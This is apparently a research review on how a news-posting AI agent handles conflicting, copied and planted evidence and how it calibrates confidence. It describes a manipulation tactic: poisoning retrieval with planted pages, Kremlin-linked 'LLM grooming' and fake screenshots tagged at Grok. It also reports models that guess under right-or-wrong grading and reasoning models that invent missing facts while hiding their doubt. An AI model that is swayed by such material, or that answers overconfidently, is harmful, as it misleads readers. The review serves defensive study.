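Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose between memory and evidence. The system queries the model several times without the evidence and several times with it, and uses the answer from memory only if that answer is sufficiently more consistent. This method beat or nearly matched the alternatives in five of six models. It could pick the wrong answer for recent events, because a model can be consistently wrong about anything missing from its training data. Phi-4 gave the same wrong verdict every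 time on 95% of the new claims.

### Filtering, reranking and structured evidence

Developers can also process search results before the model answers. Hu and colleagues tried three methods. Reranking scores documents by subject and date and gives the model only the highest-scoring ones. Filtering uses a reasoning model to judge whether each document is relevant, meets the exact terms of the question and seems reliable. The structured-evidence method extracts a possible answer from each document, along with a date and source where available, and then compares these records.

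The table shows how often GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly. With the correct evidence alone and no extra processing, it scored 70.8%.

| Documents added to the correct evidence | No processing | Reranking | Filtering | Structured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Outdated and near-miss | 55.6% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Those plus planted, sources shown | 43.1% | 40.3% | 57.6% | 35.4% |
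| Those plus planted, sources hidden | 34.0% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 34.7% |

Reranking never helped this model, which makes sense because a planted document with a recent date and the right subject scores as well as a genuine one. Filtering helped a great deal when there were planted documents, but did slightly worse than no processing when there were none. Qwen3.8-27B showed much the same pattern. The paper gives two sets of filtering results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash. One shows a gain against planted documents and the other a large loss, so it's unclear whether filtering helps that model against them.

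The gain of 14.5 points with visible sources is probably higher than it would be in practice. The planted documents carried web addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which a filter can reject without reading the text, and people who spread hoaxes usually choose less obvious names. The gain of 9.1 points with hidden sources is more realistic, but the model was still wrong more than half the time.

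Filtering can also hide disagreement between sources, which the test could not show. At 15:00, the agent has reports of a missile and a government statement about a fuel accident. A filter that has to pick the reliable account might discard either one, and the agent would then write as if nobody disagreed. For a contested claim, the agent should keep the main accounts and attribute each one. Structured evidence suits this better, even though it did little for accuracy, because it records what each source reported and when.

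### What the tests leave out

All of these tests mark responses against one settled answer, so they can't show how well an agent handles a claim that nobody has settled. Zhang and colleagues went furthest to avoid such claims, instructing the model that wrote their questions to leave out facts that were likely to change, such as the number of victims. They are working on a separate test for answers that change as events unfold. TREK does cover changing facts, but they typically change over days or weeks, and each question has an answer for its date.

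The BBC test shows what can go wrong when the facts are still changing. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the BBC reported that the nine dead included six children. GPT-5 answered five, citing People magazine's website. The researchers marked this as an error, and it may well have been one. But if the reports differed, the best post would have given both figures with their sources, and a multiple-choice test can't give credit for that.

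Some of the marking rules penalise caution. In one of TREK's three collections, an answer to an ordinary question is marked wrong if it doubts whether the event happened. In another, an answer that declines to commit gets no marks. These rules are reasonable when the answer is known. At 14:40, however, the best available answer about the harbour is that the cause has not been established. A model tuned to do well on these tests would have learned to name a cause.

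High scores therefore show that an agent can find already established facts, such as the time of the explosion or the name of the port. They provide very little evidence of whether it would recognise that the cause is still unknown.

### A thousand posts a day

The best chatbot in the BBC test was wrong 4.4% of the time. If an agent posted 1,000 times a day and every post depended on one fact of that kind, it would publish about 44 false posts a day. That is one every 33 minutes, or some 16,000 a year. Other assumptions give higher numbers:

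| Assumption | Error rate | False posts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per post, best overall score | 4.4% | 44 |
| One fact per post, in Hindi | 10.0% | 100 |
| Three facts per post, errors independent | 12.6% | 126 |
| One fact per post, no answer options | 15.7% | 157 |

The third row is 1 − 0.956³, the chance that at least one of three facts is wrong if errors are independent. In a real post, errors would often come from the same bad page, so fewer posts would contain errors, but those posts would contain more of them. The last row is a rough estimate because it subtracts the 11.3 points that Gemini 3 Flash lost without answer options on a single day.

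An agent's error rate could be lower than any of these, because newer models may do better and a football result is easier to get right than an obscure detail from a BBC report. The rate could also be higher, because the BBC questions had settled answers and came from a careful news organisation. The errors would probably be spread unevenly over the day, and most might fall in the first hours of a confusing event, when the most people are reading.

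An agent posting 1,000 times a day would need to be right more than 99.9% of the time to average fewer than one false post a day. It would be easier to post less: at 30 posts a day, an error rate of 4.4% produces about 1.3 false posts. The agent could also hold back the posts most likely to be wrong. If it withheld 100 of the 1,000 posts, and those included 30 of the 44 false ones, it would publish 14 false posts out of 900, an error rate of 1.6%.

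## What should an agent do when reports repeat or contradict each other?

At 14:40 the harbour agent has three news reports of a missile. They are strong evidence if each site learned of the missile separately, but add almost nothing if all three copied the anonymous post. Twenty minutes later the government contradicts them. The agent has to work out how many independent sources each account has before it can weigh one against the other.

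### Three reports or one

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that a missile caused the explosion, and that each report of a missile is four times as likely if there was a missile as if there wasn't. Both figures are invented. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, and by Bayes' rule each independent report multiplies the odds by four.

| What the agent has | Odds of a missile | Probability |
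|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Two independent reports | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Three independent reports | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Three copies of one post | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

The site would have published a copy whether or not the post was true, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's probability. An agent that counts the three copies as separate evidence raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.94 without learning anything new about the explosion.

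Many reports fall between these extremes, as when an editor makes one phone call before repeating a post. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) quotes a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors are partly shared, in which k estimates are worth k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones if any two errors have correlation ρ. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5 independent ones. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no claims, but it would put the harbour odds at 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Any number of reports with that correlation would be worth less than two independent ones, so the probability would stay below 0.8.

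Two reporters who call the same ministry will write different articles but share the ministry's mistakes. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses "false corroboration" for mistaking several summaries or search results from one source for agreement. Its rule, which software can apply, is to trace each claim back to its origins and treat two claims as independent only if each has a known origin and they share none. A site that writes "reports say" and links to nothing therefore can't serve as a second source.

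A source's silence can also be evidence. *Split the Labor* (2026), which adds up evidence from several sources in the same way, counts an informed source's silence about a claim as evidence against it. If a news agency has a reporter at the harbour and has published three updates by 14:40 without mentioning a missile, the agent should somewhat lower its estimate of the probability that there was one.

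### Tracing a report to its origin

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many matching articles were outside it. Of the 150 matching pairs they sorted by cause, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches, caused by things like identical login pages.

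An agent has several ways to find out whether the three harbour reports share an origin:

- It can search for an unusual sentence from one report. Shared mistakes, such as the same misspelt ship's name, are better evidence of copying than shared facts, because accurate reports agree anyway.
- It can run an image search to find where a photograph appeared earlier.
- It can compare publication times. A report from 14:12 can't have copied a post from 14:20, although some sites show the time of the last update instead.
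- It can follow each attribution to a person or document. If all three lead to the anonymous post, they count as one report.

A search for shared wording misses reports that have been rewritten. Metales and colleagues' software, which compares overlapping five-word sequences, matched 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened and stripped of their agency credit, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. A second method checks how many of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the researchers told that model to add invented details, the method still caught 74%.

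The second method is much weaker on human journalism. It recognised only 17% of article pairs that came from the same source, because journalists who rewrite a press release or agency story usually add facts of their own. Neither method can detect when two outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other. They also wouldn't help with an error like the one in Boston in 2013, when confused officials misled more than one newsroom. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, so an agent should count reports as one unless it can see that they have separate origins.

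This cautious rule sometimes discards useful evidence. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, models estimated the probability of a hidden fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. In one version, each source's three reports shared a label but erred independently. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the reports erred independently and better when they were pure copies.

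Three correspondents who each interviewed a different witness deserve more weight than one, even if they work for the same agency. But with a claim as dangerous as a missile attack, it is safer for the agent to count too few sources than too many, because an unnecessary delay in posting does less harm than a false accusation.

### Do models discount copies?

Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models couldn't know the answers, and they accepted almost none of the claims without a supporting report. The table gives the share they accepted with different kinds of support:

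| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labelled as one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted far more claims after seeing three copies than after one report. Telling them that the copies were a single story made no significant difference. The outlet names also affected acceptance. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The Gemini models' increases from one report to three copies were not statistically significant, partly because Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report.

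Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the label, but it also rejected every true claim that carried one. It seems to have treated the label as a warning, since it had accepted claims 64% of the time after a single unlabelled report. It accepted claims more readily when they were reworded, including every false claim that came in three different wordings. All four models are small or have been superseded, so the exact rates may not apply to a current agent.

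Repeating a claim can make models favour it even when every repetition comes from the same source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. With one source on each side, the models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice against a single government claim, all 13 models favoured the social media claim, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two different users made the claim, the shift was 34 points if each had a separate entry, but only about 6 if both names appeared above a single entry.

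This suggests that developers could have their software give the model a claim about a missile once, with its origins listed underneath, instead of pasting in three pages that repeat it. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Further training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the repetition effect in one small model by up to 79%.

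The list of origins has to come from the agent's own software, not from the pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claim about where information came from changes the weight a model gives that information, even if nothing confirms the claim. A hoaxer can therefore make a page somewhat more credible to the agent by writing "independently confirmed by three agencies" on it.

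Removing copies before they reach the model is more reliable than instructing it to discount them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used software to pass on only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims accepted by the model phi4 fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by between 2.4 and 10 percentage points across the two models tested.

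Counting groups of copies without further judgement works badly. In a simulation, a rule that accepted any claim from two apparently separate groups let in 57% of copied lies. The software missed 8% of copies, and every missed copy looked like a second source. Each lie had ten copies, so the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Under such a rule, anyone spreading the missile rumour would benefit from publishing as many copies as possible.

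### What makes a page convincing?

Even a single report can mislead a model that judges it by the wrong features. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) showed models a web page extract for each side of contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Four of the five models tested, including Llama 2 but not GPT-4, strongly favoured text that closely matched the question. Adding the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, made models more likely to side with an extract. Scientific references and a neutral tone made no difference or made models less likely to side with it.

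If this still holds, a rumour page titled "Did a missile hit the harbour?" could have an advantage over a port authority notice titled "Incident at berth 4". In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether newer models ignore untrustworthy sources. They had a model write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of different sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. They gave each document a matching web address or other source label and instructed the tested models to disregard unreliable sources.

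In one of three tasks, the only document that answered the question was unreliable, so the model should have said it didn't know. Every model repeated the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. In another, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and the models did much better, especially if they reasoned before answering. The third task was to write a summary without using the unreliable source, and again no model succeeded consistently. The models generally scored lower on 413 pairs of real news articles, perhaps because real and fake news articles look more alike than an encyclopedia entry and a fan fiction story.

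The hardest task resembles the harbour case at 14:25, when only the anonymous post gives a cause. By 15:00 the agent can compare that post with the government's statement. An agent may therefore be most likely to repeat a rumour before anyone has contradicted it.

All the models could rank the sources correctly when asked directly, but they didn't consistently act on their rankings. A developer could therefore have the model rate every source first, then have software remove the worst ones before the model writes anything. The ratings shouldn't depend on the publisher's name alone, since Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when genuine and planted documents swapped source names.

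### Choosing a response to conflicting reports

Each of the five types of conflict that Cattan and colleagues defined calls for a different response, so a model has to recognise the type first. They gave models up to ten Google results for each question and asked them to name the type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65% correct, and four other models scored between 53% and 61%.

They also tested the answers. Without guidance, 59% to 68% of responses suited the type of conflict. This was mostly not for lack of facts, because when a question had one correct answer, the models included it about nine times out of ten. Asking a model to identify the type before answering raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 9 points, and telling it the correct type raised it by 24. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode show where the guidance helped:

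| Type of conflict | No guidance | Model identifies the type first | Model is told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different but compatible answers | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| Outdated or false answers | 74% | 76% | 80% |

Another model graded these responses, and its grades matched those of human judges in 89% of a sample. The researchers also read 40 of the unsuitable responses. On questions of opinion, Gemini often gave only one side or clearly leaned towards one. It often hedged when the sources agreed, or when they differed only because some were old. A news account with these habits would hedge about the date of a strike but take a side on whether the strike was lawful.

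Asking an agent to classify each conflict before it drafts a post is therefore worthwhile, provided the developer adds a category for facts nobody has established yet. Without that category, a model that sees a missile report and a government denial would have to call one of them false or treat the cause of an explosion as a matter of opinion.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested a harder mixture, in which some documents that seem to contradict each other are all correct and others are wrong. Their test, RAMDocs, has 500 questions about names that may belong to more than one person or thing. For instance, a model asked when Michael Jordan was born should give both the basketball player's birth year and the professor's. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer. The others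 are irrelevant or contain a false answer that the researchers inserted. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the false ones.

The researchers' method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy combines the answers and explains its decision. The first copies then see this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. Compared with giving one model all the documents together, this raised scores on RAMDocs from 32.6% to 34.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 20.6% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 25% to 28% for GPT-4o mini. The gain was larger on another test, where each question had one right answer among false documents. Llama's score there rose from 27.3% to 43.1%.

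Reading each document separately keeps a single one from getting lost among many. In a smaller test, the simpler methods' scores fell by up to 8% as one correct answer gained more supporting documents than the other. Separate reading could therefore help the harbour agent at 15:00, when it has one government statement and three missile reports. But three copies of a rumour would also have three readers arguing for it, so the software should merge copies first. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of false documents from one to three, the simpler methods' scores fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's scores also fell, but stayed higher.

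### Material planted for machines to find

Researchers wrote the false documents in these tests, but some publishers spread false claims in bulk on the open web. The best-known is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly republished from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites appear independent, so an agent that counts web addresses would treat one repeated claim as if dozens of sources had confirmed it.

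Researchers disagree about how much this affects chatbots. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24%. That rate counts non-responses as failures, although an agent deciding whether to publish a claim would often have been right to stay silent.

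*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Researchers in Manchester and Bern gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers concluded that chatbots use such sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little, and not because anyone has successfully manipulated the models.

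Later studies fit this explanation fairly well. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The share of answers citing sources that hostile states own or influence was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, so they attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants find pages. These rates aren't comparable with GDI's, because an answer can cite such a source without endorsing it.

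How often a model refutes a planted claim also matters. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin and 52% refuted them.

The high and low figures can both be right. NewsGuard and GDI looked where planted material was most likely to succeed, so their high rates don't describe ordinary news questions. But the first minutes of a live event are a data void too, because reliable outlets haven't had time to publish anything about the cause. The low average that Alyukov and colleagues found is therefore little reassurance about an agent that posts at 14:25.

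GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. This would stop the agent from citing a known Pravda site directly, but it could still pick up planted claims from pages it trusts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, and that material from the network had appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. An agent that finds a surprising claim on Wikipedia should check the source cited for it.

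Some planted material targets one chatbot by name. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) describes an X account that posted screenshots of invented headlines and tagged Grok, often with "yes or no". The account's profile labeled it parody, but many of the pictures had no such label. One screenshot claimed that attackers had slashed a Jewish teacher, while the caption accused the teacher of faking the attack. The photograph came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation. A chatbot that answered only yes or no would have missed this, because it would have treated the picture as evidence about an attack.

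The fact-checkers showed that another of the headlines was fake, using methods an agent could copy. An image search led them to a 2022 article in the Sydney Morning Herald. They searched the New York Post's website for the subject, and used Google to search the site for the exact headline, but found nothing. The screenshots also lacked the byline, date and photo credit that a real article would have. An agent should treat a screenshot of a news report as a claim that the report exists, and should not attribute anything to the newspaper until it finds the article on the newspaper's site.

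### When to report both sides

Once the agent knows where the two harbour accounts come from, it can include both and attribute each one. The best argument for this is that early accounts are often wrong, even when they come from officials, but a post that attributes each account stays accurate if one turns out to be false. Including both also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes, because a model that can't reliably recognise a false document shouldn't choose one account without telling readers about the other.

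The opposing argument is that giving two accounts equal space suggests the evidence for them is roughly equal. When one account has much stronger evidence, journalists call this false balance. A government can easily deny anything in a press release, and an agent that always adds "but accounts differ" helps it cast doubt on a well-documented strike. Some models tend to hedge even on settled facts, which makes this more likely.

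How much a denial should count depends on how likely the government would be to issue it even if it were false. Suppose this government would blame a fuel accident in 95% of cases where there was no missile, but also in 60% of cases where there was one, because a missile would expose its poor defences. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, so an agent that had put the probability of a missile at 0.50 should lower it to 0.39. Now suppose investigators also find missile parts, and that such a find is 1,000 times more likely if there was a missile strike than if there wasn't. The odds of a strike rise to about 630 to 1, and the denial hardly matters. These figures are invented too, but they show why the agent should look at the evidence on each side rather than the number of sides.

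The argument for reporting both accounts is stronger when the fact is unsettled, provided each account has a source that readers can assess. The missile account at 15:00 has no such source if it rests on one anonymous post and its copies. "Some say it was a missile, but the government says it was an accident" would present a rumour as equal to an official statement. A better post would be "The government says it was a fuel accident. No independent investigator has confirmed the cause." If a named harbour pilot says she saw a missile, her account belongs in the post too.

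When someone denies an established fact, the evidence for the fact outweighs the denial, and the post should give the evidence first: "Investigators have recovered missile parts from the harbour. The government still says it was a fuel accident but has not explained the parts." The denial is worth including because readers may want to know the government's position. If the government later produces evidence, such as proof that the parts were planted, the agent has to reconsider. Several laboratories that examined the same parts would not be independent sources on whether they were planted, since planted parts would have deceived them all.

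An agent should also give both sides when a dispute is about meaning, such as whether the strike was lawful, however many websites repeat each government's view. But legal arguments often contain factual claims, which the agent has to check separately. "We attacked because the port was storing weapons" is partly a claim about what was in the port, and the attack doesn't make that claim true.

A dispute can also change from one kind to another. "The cause has not been established" is accurate at 15:00, but if investigators identify the missile a month later, an agent that keeps repeating it will create the false balance it was trying to avoid.

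## Can a model tell when it does not know?

An agent that should post only what is probably true needs to estimate how likely each draft is to be true. Its estimates also have to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the drafts it rates 90% likely turn out to be true.

### Calibration and coverage

The table shows an invented record of 1,000 drafts, each containing one claim that the developer checked once the facts were settled.

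| Stated confidence | Drafts | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 70% | 300 | 201 | 67% |
| 90% | 500 | 375 | 75% |

This agent is well calibrated at 50% and 70% but overconfident at 90%, where a quarter of its drafts are false.

Selective answering means releasing only the drafts that reach a confidence threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage, the share of answers released, and selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. If the agent posts everything, its risk is 32%. A threshold of 70% gives 80% coverage and 28% risk. A threshold of 90% gives 50% coverage and 25% risk, so the agent withholds half its drafts, including 305 true ones, and lowers its risk by only seven percentage points. If the drafts with 90% confidence had been true 90% of the time, the risk would have been 10%.

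Besides being calibrated, an agent's confidence has to be higher for true drafts than for false ones. An agent that gave all 1,000 drafts a confidence of 68% would be perfectly calibrated, since 680 of them are true, but no threshold could separate the true drafts from the false ones.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. *CalibraRL* (2026) averages the probabilities of the tokens in a response and uses the result as a measure of confidence. This method needs no extra prompts or samples, but it assumes that text to which the model assigns a high probability is also likely to be true.

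A sentence's average token probability can be high even when the model gave a low probability to the one word that matters. If nine of the ten tokens in a sentence about the harbour have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, "missile", has 0.40, the average is still 0.93. A token can also be probable just because it appears on a page the model is reading.

Post-training can make these probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but it was less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses and penalises others.

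Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This assumes that the model has usable information about its own reliability and that the percentage reflects it. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both token probabilities and stated confidence as limited without special training, particularly when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

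The confidence figures that models state also tend to be coarse. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to report its confidence gave only values with one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9. For such a model, a threshold of 0.91 has the same effect as one of 0.99.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a measure of this. It groups answers by meaning, so that "a fuel accident" and "burning fuel caused it" count as one answer, and then measures how evenly the answers are spread:

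entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers give fuel as the cause, the entropy is 0 bits. If eight give fuel and two give a missile, it is 0.72 bits, and for an even split it is 1 bit. The method assumes that a model's wrong answers will vary from one attempt to the next.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in their updated 2026 Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained on any question where it judged its two answers inconsistent. The rates of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

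| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third of Claude's. The check missed the rest because the model gave much the same wrong answer twice. It also removed correct answers to between 3% and 13% of all questions.

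### Conformal methods and new kinds of event

Conformal methods turn any confidence score into a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer collects 99 false claims from past news, records the agent's score for each, and lets the agent post a new claim only if it scores above the fifth-highest of these. If a new false claim comes from the same mixture as the old ones, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and being posted.

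The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, though poor scores will block many true claims. It also limits only the share of false claims that get through, so a large share of the agent's posts can still be false. If the agent drafts 500 false claims and 100 true ones, and about 25 of the false ones and 50 of the true ones pass, about a third of its posts will be false.

The assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have been any of the old ones, so their order carries no information. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) relies on the same assumption for questions about images. Its bound limits the risk that the system withholds correct answers, and applies to new groups of images that are exchangeable with the calibration groups. It offers no guarantee for images from other sources.

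Live events break this assumption. The developer can label a past claim false only after someone has settled the matter, and by then the web contains corrections that did not exist in the first hour. If the agent scored the old false claims with those corrections available, it gave them lower scores than it would have on the day. In the harbour case, a false claim supported by three news reports could easily score above the threshold. If 40% of such claims did, the real rate would be eight times the promised 5%.

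A war can also change the mix of rumours overnight. Claims about one event tend to be wrong together, so 50 false posts about the harbour may all come from a single mistake. The developer can reduce these problems by saving what was online in the first hour of many past events, scoring claims against those pages, and treating each event as one case. This still gives no guarantee for an event unlike any in the collection.

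### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure it is. Nine of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still rate an answer with invented facts above an honest refusal. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, which favours models that guess.

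The errors begin in pre-training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Web search supplies missing facts, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

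Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, into each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 points for answering, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2.

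In the Nature experiment, announcing a 1-point penalty raised the four models' scores by 3 to 20 points out of 100 compared with applying it unannounced. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. A developer who tells an agent to post only when it is 90% sure therefore can't assume that 90% of its posts will be right.

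Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when they use a chatbot. This is less of a problem for a posting agent, because its developer writes the instructions and can include a target.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* tests whether models avoid giving a definite answer when they should. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or leave out essential information. Others are about facts that may have changed since training. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of maths and science problems by deleting the information before the final question.

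In a test of 20 models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On questions about changing facts, models that answered more accurately tended to abstain less. Another language model labeled whether each response counted as abstention, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

The researchers compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Most surprisingly, abstention fell by an average of 24% in the reasoning models. It fell even in maths and science, where this training improves accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving one of them more room to reason made its answers more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, and on one set of maths problems made it worse.

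In many cases, doubt appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers often do not reflect this. This suggests that software should check an agent's reasoning as well as its draft. But this check would also stop some good posts, because models trained to criticise their own work express doubt about correct answers too.

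Instructions describing when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention. AbstentionBench expresses doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness. All the models tested are now old, and developers have since begun to train models directly to abstain.

### Training that rewards abstention

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) confirms that extra reasoning can lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have abstained, and shows that training can make this less common. Beam is a language model with adjustable reasoning effort. Before the training, it gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. After the training, this fell to 12%.

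A training question on which every response is wrong can't teach the model to abstain, because there is no abstention to reward. Beam's developers therefore chose questions that produced a mix of abstentions and wrong answers, along with others that produced abstentions and correct answers, so that the model would also learn when to answer.

He and colleagues trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target appears in the prompt. An earlier attempt had failed, with an error rate that barely changed with the target. The training method has the model answer a question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. They traced the failure to that division, which removes the information about how bad a mistake is. If half the answers are right and half wrong, each right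 answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9.

Without the division, the values are +1 and −1 for a penalty of 1 point, but +5 and −5 for a penalty of 9. The researchers also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, because very large penalties made training unstable. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

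Averaged over eight tests, the model was still nine percentage points short of the 90% target, and on some tests it fell much further short. A bigger version met its targets almost exactly on maths problems, but on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points below target. A model with ordinary training missed by the same amount. The bigger version lost fewer points in scoring than the ordinary model, apparently because it answered less often, but its answers were little more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which confidence training can do less to address. An agent writing about names, dates and casualty figures faces questions more like those in SimpleQA than maths problems, although it can search for answers.

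### What caution costs

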